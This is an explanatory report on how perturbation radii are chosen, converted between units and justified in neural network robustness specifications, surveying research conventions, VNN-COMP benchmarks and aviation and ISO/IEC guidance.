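# Choosing and justifying perturbation radii in neural network robustness specifications

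## What a perturbation radius is and how to read its units

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A very small change to its input can change its output, a weakness that Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to in 2013. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the neural network specification language Vehicle, illustrates this with a handwritten digit. A classifier labels the original image a 0, but after a faint disturbance it labels the image a 5, although any person would still read it as a 0.

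A robustness specification requires that a network's output stay the same, or change only a little, when the input moves by at most a stated amount. That amount is called the perturbation radius and is usually written ε (epsilon). A verifier, a program that searches for a mathematical proof, can check whether a network meets the specification. The proof covers only changes within the radius, so somebody has to choose the radius and be able to justify it. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) listed this choice as an open problem.

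### Local robustness

A neural network is a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the brightness values of an image, and returns another list of numbers. A classifier returns one score per label, F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

A specification starts from a nominal input x₀, which is an unperturbed input such as one photograph from a test set. Around it lies the perturbation set, all the inputs that the specification treats as variants of x₀. In the simplest case this set is a ball, B(x₀, ε) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}, where the double bars stand for some measure of the size of a change. The network is locally robust at x₀ if the right label i wins everywhere in the set:

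for every x in B(x₀, ε) and every label j other than i, Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x) > 0.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) gives the definition in this form and calls ε a "user-specified" threshold, which is accurate because the mathematics does not determine its value.

Definitions of the label i differ. Katz and colleagues use the label that the network itself assigns to x₀, whereas the Vehicle tutorial uses the label recorded in the dataset. Suppose a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and still does so under every small perturbation. The network is robust at that image under the first definition, but under the second it fails at every radius, including zero.

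An output can change and still be acceptable. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's practical guidance, Grese and Pasareanu describe a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. A specification for this network might require only that no disturbance change a fast classification to slow, while allowing a change from fast to medium.

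When the output is a number, "the same label" has no meaning, and the specification needs an output tolerance δ (delta), the largest output change that it allows:

for every x in B(x₀, ε), |F(x) − F(x₀)| ≤ δ.

A specification of this kind would apply to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance in metres from the taxiway centreline using a camera image. The specification compares the network's estimates throughout the ball with its own estimate at x₀, so a network with the same two-metre error at x₀ and everywhere else in the ball meets it at any tolerance.

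Katz and colleagues used a close variant of this definition that applies the tolerance to each label's score. They tested it on a prototype network of ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to keep aircraft from colliding, at five arbitrary input points with the input radius held at 0.018. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the scores, the network was robust at three points, with 0.02 at four, and with 0.03 at all five. Anyone writing a specification with a numerical tolerance therefore has to justify both the radius and the tolerance, because shrinking the radius or raising the tolerance makes the specification easier to meet.

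Papers use ε and δ for different quantities, so it is worth checking a paper's definitions before copying a value from it. Katz and colleagues write δ for the input radius and ε for the output change, the reverse of this report's convention. Grese and Pasareanu also write δ for the input radius, and they characterise local robustness by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. In Geng and colleagues, ε is the radius, but δ is a factor unrelated to input or output changes.

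### The L∞ and L2 norms

A norm expresses the size of a set of changes as a single number. If an input (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) becomes (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), its values change by +0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one value, here 0.04. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. A specification with radius ε = 0.04 therefore includes the changed input under L∞ but not under L2.

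For an input with three values, the L∞ ball is a cube because every value may change by the full radius at the same time. In L2 the radius limits the combined size of the changes, so the ball is a sphere that fits inside the cube of the same radius. If the radius is 0.04 and all three values change by 0.04, the change reaches a corner of the cube, where its L2 size is 0.069. This gap grows with the number of values, so it matters a good deal for images.

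### What a verifier can answer

An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows the three possible verdicts. It has three inputs and two labels, A and B, with scores

A = 4x₁ + x₃ and B = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.6.

At the nominal input (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), the scores are 2.8 and 2.5, so the network outputs A with a margin of 0.3. For an input (x₁, x₂, x₃), the margin is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1.6. If each value may change by up to ε, the worst case is that x₁ and x₃ fall by ε and x₂ rises by ε, which reduces the margin by 6ε.

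At an L∞ radius of 0.04, the margin cannot drop below 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06, so label A wins everywhere in the cube and the correct verdict is "verified". At a radius of 0.06, the input (0.44, 0.26, 0.74) gives A a score of 2.50 and B a score of 2.56. This input is a counterexample, so the correct verdict is "falsified".

The third verdict, unresolved, means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample within its limits. Suppose a cruder tool bounds each score separately. At radius 0.04 it finds that A can fall to 2.60 and B can rise to 2.62. These ranges overlap, so the result is unresolved. The property is still true, because A reaches its low value only at x₁ = 0.46 and B reaches its high value only at x₁ = 0.54, and no input has both. Real verifiers tighten such bounds by splitting the problem into pieces, but large networks require so many pieces that time runs out.

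Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. With 1,000 seconds per image, it certified one network as correct and robust at a radius of 2/255 on 60.28% of 10,000 small colour test photographs. It ran out of time on another 14.33%, so the true share of images on which the network is correct and robust lies between 60.28% and 74.61%.

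Tools often report the verdicts as "unsat" and "sat". The query describes a counterexample, so "unsat" (no such input exists) means verified and "sat" means falsified. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which defines the standard query format, points out that computers usually run networks in finite-precision arithmetic, while verifiers often treat them as functions on exact real numbers. A "verified" result from such a verifier applies to the idealised function, and when the network runs, rounding error may exceed a margin close to zero.

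### Why the radius carries the claim

If ε′ is smaller than ε, the ball of radius ε′ lies inside the ball of radius ε. A property verified at one radius therefore holds at every smaller radius, and a property falsified at one radius fails at every larger one. An unresolved verdict implies nothing about other radii. Each nominal input has one threshold radius at which the property stops holding. For the small network above, it is 0.05 in L∞, where 6ε equals the margin of 0.3.

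Suppose a network classifies x₀ correctly with margin m, and no difference between two scores changes by more than K per unit of L∞ change in the input. Then the network is robust at x₀ for every radius below m/K. Networks built from continuous operations, which include nearly all those in use, have such a K at least near x₀. So a correct answer with any positive margin is enough to pass at some radius above zero, even if the network misclassifies inputs only slightly farther away.

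Any classifier that does not give every input the same label will fail if the radius is large enough. For each nominal input, some other input gets a different label, and the classifier fails at every radius equal to or greater than the distance between the two. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in L∞, so a specification with ε = 1 can be met only by a useless classifier that gives every image the same label.

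Saying that a network is robust at an image is uninformative unless the radius is given. Nearly every network that classifies the image correctly is robust at some small enough radius, and no useful network is robust at every radius. Someone who picks the radius after seeing the verifier's results can therefore choose one at which the network passes.

Earlier editions of the competition had the same problem on a small scale, because they accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by a fixed tolerance. This in effect enlarged the radius. Ladner and colleagues note that one tool could then prove the original property while another got credit for a counterexample that was valid only under the relaxed limits. From 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original limits exactly, and only the output check keeps a tolerance, of 0.0001.

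### Converting between units

An 8-bit colour image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and each step is one grey level. Many programs first divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. Many then normalise the values by subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ. Normalising divides a radius by σ, but subtracting μ has no effect because it cancels in the difference between two inputs: (x − μ)/σ − (x₀ − μ)/σ = (x − x₀)/σ.

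The same change to an image can be written as different numbers, depending on the units. A change of 8 grey levels, the most familiar radius in image research, is 8/255, or 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale. Dividing that by a standard deviation of 0.25 gives 0.125.

| Grey levels | On a 0 to 1 scale | After division by 0.25 | Largest L2 change over 3,072 values, 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.22 |
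| 2 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.157 | 2.17 |

A radius of 0.031 means 8 grey levels on inputs scaled to [0, 1], but 2 grey levels on inputs then normalised with a standard deviation of 0.25. An engineer who means 8 grey levels but enters 0.031 into a verifier whose network expects normalised inputs therefore gets a proof for 2. The proof is correct but covers only a quarter of the intended radius. Conversely, entering 0.125 for unnormalised inputs specifies 32 grey levels and will probably produce counterexamples that are irrelevant to the intended specification. Programs also often use a separate standard deviation for each colour. With 0.25 for red and 0.20 for blue, 8 grey levels become 0.125 in red and 0.157 in blue, so no single normalised radius is correct for the whole image.

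The last column of the table converts between norms. A 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each value changes by ε, the L2 size of the change is √(3,072 × ε²), or about 55.4 times ε. For ε = 8/255, that is 1.74. An L∞ radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 1.74 are not equivalent, because the L2 ball also contains larger changes concentrated in a few pixels. Conversely, a proof of robustness at an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to an L∞ radius of 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, a little over 2 grey levels.

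Published radii come in all of these units and several more. The benchmarks of the 2026 competition include image radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, and traffic-sign problems with radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The traffic-sign radii are in raw grey levels, as *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) shows with an example in which ε = 10 lets a pixel of value 24 range from 14 to 34. A traffic-sign radius of 10 is therefore equivalent to 10/255, which is 1.25 times as large as 8/255, although the unconverted number is about 300 times as large.

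The same competition includes a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings, with perturbations of 5% to 40%. The size of these perturbations depends on what the percentage is taken of. For a reading of 40 from a sensor with a range of 0 to 200, 5% of the reading is 2 and 5% of the range is 10.

### What must accompany a radius

A complete statement might be, "For each of these 500 photographs, the network gives the correct label whenever no colour value in the camera's 8-bit image, before resizing and normalisation, changes by more than 8 grey levels, with all values kept between 0 and 255." Besides the radius, this specifies the norm, the scale, the point in the processing chain where the perturbation is applied, the clipping, and the set of nominal inputs. If any of these is missing, two readers can interpret the same ε differently.

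A perturbation radius applies at the point in the processing chain where the disturbance enters. An image may be compressed, cropped, resized and normalised between the camera and the network, so a change of 8 grey levels at the camera may not be a change of 8 grey levels at the network. For example, resizing by averaging blocks of four pixels preserves a uniform brightening but halves the standard deviation of noise that is independent in each pixel.

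Some radii measure camera movement instead of changes to pixel values. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues list has radii of, for instance, 0.00001 metres of travel or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, and uses a three-dimensional model of the room to compute how far each pixel can change as a result. Verifiers receive only the resulting bounds. A typical query in VNN-LIB, the format that Roy and colleagues define, contains a lower and an upper bound for each input value. It need not contain the radius, its unit, or the steps that led to the bounds, so these must be recorded elsewhere.

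Clipping removes inputs that cannot occur. With a radius of 8, a pixel with value 3 could range from −5 to 11, but cameras don't return negative values, so clipping leaves 0 to 11. The Vehicle tutorial includes this restriction in the property by applying the requirement on the label only to valid images, those with every value between 0 and 1. A proof without clipping is stronger and implies the clipped result, but a counterexample found without clipping may be an image that no sensor could produce, and so may not show a failure that matters in practice.

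The last item, the set of nominal inputs, limits the claim as much as the radius does. Local robustness at 500 photographs is a separate result for each photograph, and Katz and colleagues list as a drawback of the definition that these results need not carry over to unchecked inputs. Geng and colleagues show how wide the gaps can be on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In their illustration, the network classifies as an 8 an image at an L∞ distance of 0.2 from a training image of a 1, so the provable radius around that training image must be smaller than 0.2. The test image closest to that training image among all the training images is further away than that, so it lies outside the verified neighbourhood. In their experiments, the verified neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images.

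### Required radius, achieved radius and upper limit

The required radius is the one that the operating conditions and hazard analysis call for. Engineers set it without looking at the network, so that they don't lower the requirement to what a weak network can meet.

The achieved radius is the largest radius at which a given network has been shown to be robust at a given input. If the value is exact, it is called the critical epsilon. The achieved radius is specific to one network, one input and one norm. For the three-input network above, it is 0.05 in L∞ and 0.080 in L2.

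The upper limit is the radius beyond which the correct output may change. For example, a perturbation large enough to turn a handwritten 1 into a 7 should change the label, so a specification that requires the label to stay the same at that radius is wrong, even if a network satisfies it.

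## How research papers and competitions choose their radii

Few published radii come from an application's requirements. Researchers mostly picked them to demonstrate an attack or to compare ways of training robust networks, and later papers copied them. In competitions, the people who propose the problems often pick the radius, images and networks together to make the problems suitably difficult for verification tools. These reasons are sensible in research, but they don't establish how far a real input may move from its nominal value.

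### Where the standard values came from

One of the oldest values still in use is 0.007. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a network labelled a panda and changed each input value by at most 0.007. The network then labelled it a gibbon. They chose 0.007 because it corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network converts grey levels to real numbers, and a classifier's output should not depend on differences smaller than the image format can record.

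A radius of 0.007 fits a scale from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 2/255, or about 0.0078. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 is 1.8 grey levels, so copying the number to that scale doubles the perturbation.

For MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, the same three researchers used a much larger radius of 0.25 because the images are nearly black and white. A value close to 0 means no ink, and one close to 1 means ink. If no value changes by more than 0.25, blank values stay at or below 0.25 and inked values stay at or above 0.75. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 then recovers the original image. The argument works for any radius below 0.5 but fails at 0.5, where every value can become the same mid-grey. It depends on the images being black and white, so it doesn't transfer to photographs, where an object may differ from its background by only 0.25.

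*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, made 0.3 the standard radius for MNIST and 8/255 the standard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Madry and colleagues trained networks to withstand strong attacks within those radii, then invited others to attack the networks within the same radii, which gave later defences a common benchmark. They treated the L∞ ball as a natural way to describe small changes and left better measures of visual similarity to future work. They did not derive either radius from the properties of a camera or the needs of an application. The MNIST value still fits the ink argument, but no equivalent argument supports the CIFAR-10 value, so experiments are needed to test whether people can still recognise an image after a change of 8 grey levels.

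Researchers who wanted proofs chose smaller radii. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used 0.1 on MNIST in their 2017 work on provably robust networks, and a 2018 follow-up with colleagues reported its main CIFAR-10 result at 2/255. Proving that no attack exists is harder than surviving the known attacks, and it gets much harder as the radius grows. Ladner and colleagues reported figures in 2026 for two networks with the same basic architecture and training method. The one trained for 2/255 labels 83.54% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a verifier certified it on 66.04%. The one trained for 8/255 labels only 57.19% correctly, and the verifier certified it on 35.49%. The smaller radius is popular because it leaves a more useful classifier, which is unrelated to how much real photographs vary.

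The usual L∞ radius for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, is 4/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Francesco Croce and colleagues started in 2020 to rank defences, uses this value for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It also ranks CIFAR-10 defences at an L2 radius of 0.5. Both datasets consist of ordinary photographs, so camera noise is unlikely to explain why the L∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is twice the one for ImageNet.

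Radii for networks that don't process images have a similar history. When Katz and colleagues introduced their verifier Reluplex in 2017, they tested one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks at five arbitrary points with radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Their follow-up paper fixed the radius at 0.018 without giving a reason. The inputs of these networks are a distance, two angles and two speeds, all rescaled to similar ranges. If the rescaling maps both 60,000 feet and a full circle to 1, a radius of 0.018 allows an error of 1,080 feet in distance and 6.5 degrees in each angle. A tracking sensor's distance and angle errors need not be in that proportion.

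### Why Katz and colleagues wanted radii to differ between points

In the follow-up paper, Katz and colleagues also listed the choice of radius as an open problem. They argued that each nominal input needs its own minimum radius. An input deep inside a region with one correct label should be highly robust, but for an input close to the boundary between two labels, "even a tiny δ may be acceptable", where δ is the radius.

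A classifier might be required to label an obstacle "near" within 100 metres and "far" beyond that. The label should stay the same if the input distance rises from 20 to 70 metres, but should change if it rises from 99 to 101. Using a radius of 5 metres everywhere would make the specification weak at 20 metres and wrong at 99 metres, where it would require the label "near" for an obstacle 104 metres away.

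The distance to the boundary limits how much robustness it is sensible to demand, but it does not determine the size of the disturbance. A rangefinder with an error of up to 5 metres can be off by that much at 99 metres as well as at 20. Shrinking the radius near the 100-metre boundary makes the specification satisfiable, but the system's designers still have to handle the sensor error, for example by accepting either label between 95 and 105 metres.

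Katz and colleagues looked for definitions that would avoid setting a radius point by point. One of them, global robustness, requires that whenever two inputs in a region lie within the radius of each other, the network's scores for them differ by no more than a small tolerance. One radius and one tolerance therefore apply to the whole region. Global robustness is harder to check because the verifier has to handle two copies of the network at once and search a wide region instead of a small neighbourhood. At the time, Reluplex could check local robustness on networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only on networks with a few dozen.

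They therefore recommended checking individual points with a tolerance on each score, the compromise they had tested on ACAS Xu. This also works near a decision boundary, where scores can change gradually while the label flips. Someone still has to choose the points, the radius and the tolerance. They said one radius and tolerance might work for all points, which would save manual work, and they hoped for automatic methods that would account for the distribution of the training data.

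Two of their other suggestions became common practice. The first is to have a verifier find the largest radius at which a network is robust at a given point by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the threshold. The result is the achieved radius. The second concerns the choice of regions for global robustness. The networks consist of units that either pass a value on or output zero, and a verifier has less work where few units can switch between the two. As early as 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested choosing such regions to speed up verification.

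### Why a competition needs problems of the right difficulty

The verification competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Research groups and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours, which keeps the number of images small.

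*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system that the 2026 edition kept. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100. A benchmark has no effect on the ranking if every tool solves every instance, because they all receive 100, or if no tool can solve any.

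Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier entered in 2026, partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It runs a standard attack and then tries a quick proof. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 main-track instances, while the winner solved 3,164.

Changing the radius is a convenient way to control how hard an instance is. When the radius is far below an image's threshold, a quick proof usually succeeds, and when it is far above, an attack finds a counterexample almost at once. The hard instances are near the threshold, so anyone designing a benchmark to tell verifiers apart has to choose the radius, the images or both based on how the network behaves.

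### Selecting images and radii by difficulty

The benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image network that is harder to verify than older designs, uses a radius of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Its proposers removed every image for which a gradient-guided attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every image that a simple bounding method could already prove robust. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each of two networks, which correctly label only 59.78% and 62.21% of undisturbed test images. Because the proposers removed both the clear failures and the easy successes, a tool that proves all 200 instances does not provide an estimate of the share of images on which the networks are robust.

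The filter has a drawback even for the competition. A tool that wrongly reports "verified" can be caught only on instances that have a counterexample, and this benchmark contains few. Its proposers acknowledge that it may not expose unsound tools. For a second benchmark, built on the CIFAR-100 dataset of photographs in 100 classes, the same team removed the images that a simple method could prove robust but kept counterexamples in around 18% of instances to help catch unsound tools.

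The CIFAR-100 networks first entered the competition in 2022, and their proposers chose a radius of 1/255 to make the difficulty appropriate. They also mixed two training methods, because networks trained purely for provability had low accuracy and were too easy to verify, while networks trained purely against attacks could not be verified at all. For one of the medium-sized networks, an attack at 1/255 failed on 40.42% of the test images, and a simple verifier proved 29.08% robust. The original instances came from the 11.34% that withstood the attack but that the simple verifier could not prove robust.

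A benchmark introduced in 2026 selects images by how long a verifier takes on them. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, using the radius each network was trained for. For each network, he sampled two instances that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of this selection but 4.99% of the original 60,000 runs. For one of the networks trained at 8/255, they make up 1.34% of the original runs.

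In other benchmarks, including one for electric power grids, the proposers adjusted the radius itself. The network takes the electrical load at each point of the grid and predicts generator settings that should satisfy the grid's physical limits. The specification allows the load to vary around a known case and requires that the predicted settings not break the limits by more than a tolerance. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers adjusted both the perturbation size and the tolerance depending on whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. They acknowledge that the perturbation "does not exactly match physical laws". For a grid operator, the natural radius would be the error in the load forecast and the natural tolerance would be the overload that the equipment can withstand, neither of which can be determined by attacking the network.

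Oval21, a benchmark from earlier editions, turned the same idea into a formula. Its proposers observed that a single radius for all images makes some properties trivial and others impossible, so they gave each pair of image and network its own radius, up to 16/255. One binary search found the largest radius at which an attack failed. Another found the smallest radius at which a simple proof method failed. With ε_low for the smaller of the two results and ε_high for the larger, the radius was

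ε = ⅓ ε_low + ⅔ ε_high.

Suppose that, for one network and image, the simple proof method fails at radii of 2/255 and above, and the attack fails at radii up to 5/255. The formula then gives a radius of 4/255. For a more robust network, with corresponding values of 5/255 and 11/255 on the same image, it gives 9/255. The second network is therefore tested at more than twice the radius, although the task is the same. The formula is useful for ranking verifiers, but a safety requirement set this way would become stricter every time the network improved.

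Difficulty can also change while the radius and the network's behaviour stay the same. Relusplitter, another 2026 benchmark, takes existing instances and rewrites each network into one that computes the same outputs but is harder to verify. The safety question is unchanged, but some tools that could solve the original instance may run out of time on the rewritten one.

### Radii without a stated reason

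Other benchmarks use fixed lists of radii. The traffic-sign benchmark applies five radii, from 1 to 15 grey levels, to three randomly selected images for each of three networks. The resulting 45 instances, at 480 seconds each, exactly fill the six-hour allowance. The proposers mention shade, faded colours and changes of perspective as difficulties of the dataset but do not connect the radii to any of these.

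Collins Aerospace presents its benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components as a realistic use case for future avionics. The benchmark's robustness properties change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40% around randomly chosen test points. Ladner and colleagues report no reason for those percentages, such as the accuracy of the sensors or their drift with age. For a sensor accurate to 1%, even the 5% radius is larger than necessary. A broken sensor that reads zero has an error of 100%, which none of the radii covers.

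MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, states its radii as camera movements, so they are easy to compare with what happens on a real robot. Its proposers call the radii tiny. A camera mount that flexes by one millimetre moves the camera 100 times as far as the travel radius of 0.00001 metres. The images are 56 pixels wide, so if the camera's view spans 60 degrees, each pixel covers about 1.1 degrees and the rotation radius of 0.00025 degrees is about 1/4,000 of a pixel. The verified movements are therefore far smaller than any that a moving robot would produce.

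The table summarises these choices. All the benchmarks except Oval21 are in the main track of the 2026 competition.

| Benchmark | Radius | Unit | How the proposers chose the radius or the instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 1/255 | Fraction of the pixel range | No reason given for the radius; removed images that were easy to attack or prove |
| CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | Fraction of the pixel range | Chose the radius for difficulty; removed images that were easy to prove |
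| Certified training | 1/255, 2/255, 8/255 | Fraction of the pixel range | Used each network's training radius; sampled images by verification time |
| Power flow | Varies | Electrical load | Adjusted the radius according to the success of a simple attack |
| Traffic signs | 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 | Grey levels | No reason given |
| Engine and component life | 5% to 40% | Percentage, base not stated | No reason given |
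| MetaRoom | 0.00001 m, 0.00025° (examples) | Metres, degrees | No reason given beyond the description "tiny" |
| Oval21 (earlier editions) | Up to 16/255, set per image | Fraction of the pixel range | Calculated the radius from the results of an attack and a simple proof method |

A few benchmarks have no comparable radius because their perturbation sets come from reworded sentences or from a generative model that has learned a type of distortion. Most of the ten ACAS Xu properties also lack one, because they describe sets of encounters between aircraft instead of balls around a nominal input. One property limits the score that the network may give to "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower than the network's own aircraft. An engineer can discuss in feet and knots whether that region is the right one, without mentioning verification tools.

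### How later papers reuse or adapt these values

Researchers also use competition radii in other work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) looks for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole on a given task. It uses a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's throughout a ball around each input. The main experiments on this property use radii "aligned with VNN-COMP", with variations in an appendix.

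Their four datasets include CIFAR-10 and TaxiNet, a collection of images for guiding a taxiing aircraft. On TaxiNet, circuits checked only on sampled inputs stayed close to the full network throughout the ball in 9.5% of cases, while circuits found with a verifier did so in all cases. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same radius, but the 9.5% applies only to that radius. A taxi-guidance engineer could not use the figure without knowing how the radius compares with the changes in light and weather that the aircraft's camera will encounter.

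Other researchers fit the radius to the network. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) propose a method that modifies a trained network to make it easier to verify. They test it on MNIST and on two medical tasks, detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings and irregular heartbeats from heart recordings. They explain that the perturbation range differs between datasets because "it depends on the robustness of each DNN" (deep neural network). The largest radii are 0.1 for MNIST, 0.01 for the brain recordings and 0.2 for the heart recordings.

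The choice affected their MNIST results. The following figures are for a network with five hidden layers of 100 units, which the researchers checked on 200 test images with the verifier ERAN.

| Radius | Verified before modification | Verified after modification | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 92% | 1.2 |
| 0.02 | 13.5% | 74.5% | 5.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 38% | 76 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 2% | Undefined |
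| 0.07 | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

The paper's headline claim is that its method lets a verifier prove up to 76 times more samples robust. That ratio matches the result at a radius of 0.03, where the verifier proved one image robust before the modification and 76 afterwards. The improvement looks modest at 0.01, and there is none at 0.07. Baninajjar and colleagues report all five radii, so readers can see the whole pattern. A range that runs from nearly full success to complete failure is a good way to compare two versions of a network.

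Fitting the radius to the network's robustness is a poor way to decide whether a seizure detector is safe. The size of the disturbance from a loose electrode or a moving patient doesn't depend on the network. If the network is fragile, the fitted range shrinks while the disturbances stay the same size. The paper notes that missing a seizure can be fatal, so the radius here ought to come from the recordings.

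### What convention is good for

The strongest reason to use a conventional radius is that it makes results comparable. If one group certifies its network on 66% of images at 2/255 and another certifies a different network on 40% at 8/255, those two numbers don't show which network is more robust. The second network might reach 70% or 45% at the smaller radius. The results can be compared directly when both groups use the same radius, dataset and norm. Comparing two verifiers requires even more uniformity, because both must be given identical problems.

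A convention also limits cherry-picking, because a developer who uses 8/255 to match everyone else has not searched for a radius at which the network passes. The protection is weak, though, because published work on colour photographs uses 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, so a developer can still choose among conventional radii that differ by up to a factor of eight. The 2026 certified-training results range from 60.28% to 66.04% for CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at 2/255, and from 34.60% to 35.49% for those at 8/255. A developer who wanted a higher figure could report results at 2/255 and truthfully describe the radius as standard.

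Neither advantage supports a safety claim. In a comparison, the radius only has to be the same for every competitor. If it is four times too small for real conditions, the ranking may still be informative because every competitor benefits from the same error. A safety claim is about one system in one environment, so the error does not cancel out. A network certified at 2/255 has no guarantee against a disturbance of 8 grey levels, no matter how it ranks.

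Selecting instances for difficulty causes a related problem. A verifier's success rate on a filtered benchmark measures how well it handles borderline cases. A safety claim needs the share of operating conditions in which the network is robust, estimated from nominal inputs that represent those conditions. The benchmark rate can be far below this share if the filter removes many easy successes, or far above it if the filter removes many images with known counterexamples.

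Once SuperSimple solves nearly all of a benchmark's instances, the organisers also have a reason to replace the benchmark with a harder one, perhaps with larger radii. A required radius, however, should change only when the equipment, the operating conditions or the understanding of the hazard changes, because faster verifiers do not increase the disturbance that a camera or sensor encounters.

A safety team can still use a conventional radius to choose between candidate networks, check that a verifier is working as expected, or detect a loss of robustness after retraining. The conventional radius may even equal the required one. In that case, the measurement or analysis that produced the required radius justifies the value, and the team would have to keep it even if the research community moved to another.

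## What standards and regulators say about the size of perturbations

The published standards and guidelines on neural networks in aviation and under European law do not specify a perturbation radius, so a safety team that cannot justify its radius by research convention cannot take one from them either. Some explain how to measure the radius a given network achieves. Others require the developer to set an acceptable level of robustness and justify it.

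### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish the 24029 series on neural network robustness. The first part, technical report TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), gives an overview of methods. It lists a "maximum stable space for perturbation resistance" as one goal of formal methods. This is the largest region around an input within which the network's output stays acceptable, and its size is the achieved radius. The report's methods for proving such a region include solvers, optimisation and abstract interpretation, which passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once. These methods all start from a finished network, so they cannot determine what radius to require.

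The second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, appeared in August 2023 and covers only how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties. ISO sells the full text, but the free preview includes the scope and definitions. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and a domain as a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. To prove stability, a user must first describe the domain, including the radius. Part 2 therefore provides a method for checking a radius but leaves its size to the user.

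### European aviation guidance

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, publishes its expectations for machine learning in concept papers. The first appeared in December 2021 and covered systems that assist a human. Issue 2, from March 2024, added systems that work with a human as a team. In slides for a conference that summer, EASA (2024) and its contractors list the objectives relevant to perturbations. Under objective LM-02, the applicant should capture requirements for "robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels". The applicant should then verify the trained model's stability (LM-12) and its robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13).

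A perturbation radius with an output tolerance is one way to meet LM-02. EASA supplies neither value, so the applicant must state both and show that the network meets them. This still constrains the applicant somewhat, because an applicant who captures the acceptable level as a requirement has to set it before seeing the verifier's results.

Aviation engineers usually call local robustness "stability". Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses "stability" for the response to perturbations around data points and "robustness" for the response to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions that a system is designed for. An engineer who looks for the radius under "robustness" may therefore be reading the wrong requirement. In LM-11, "stability" refers to the learning algorithm and concerns how much the trained model changes when the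 training data change, which does not determine a perturbation radius for the input.

SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write industry standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard on machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still unfinished in September 2025, according to *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), which also notes that the draft calls local robustness "stability". Cofer's 2023 outline of the process lists stability as one of three properties that developers verify on a trained model, but doesn't specify the size of the perturbations.

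In November 2025, EASA published a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI under rulemaking task RMT.0742. By June 2026 it had put Issue 3 of its concept paper out for comment, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical products.

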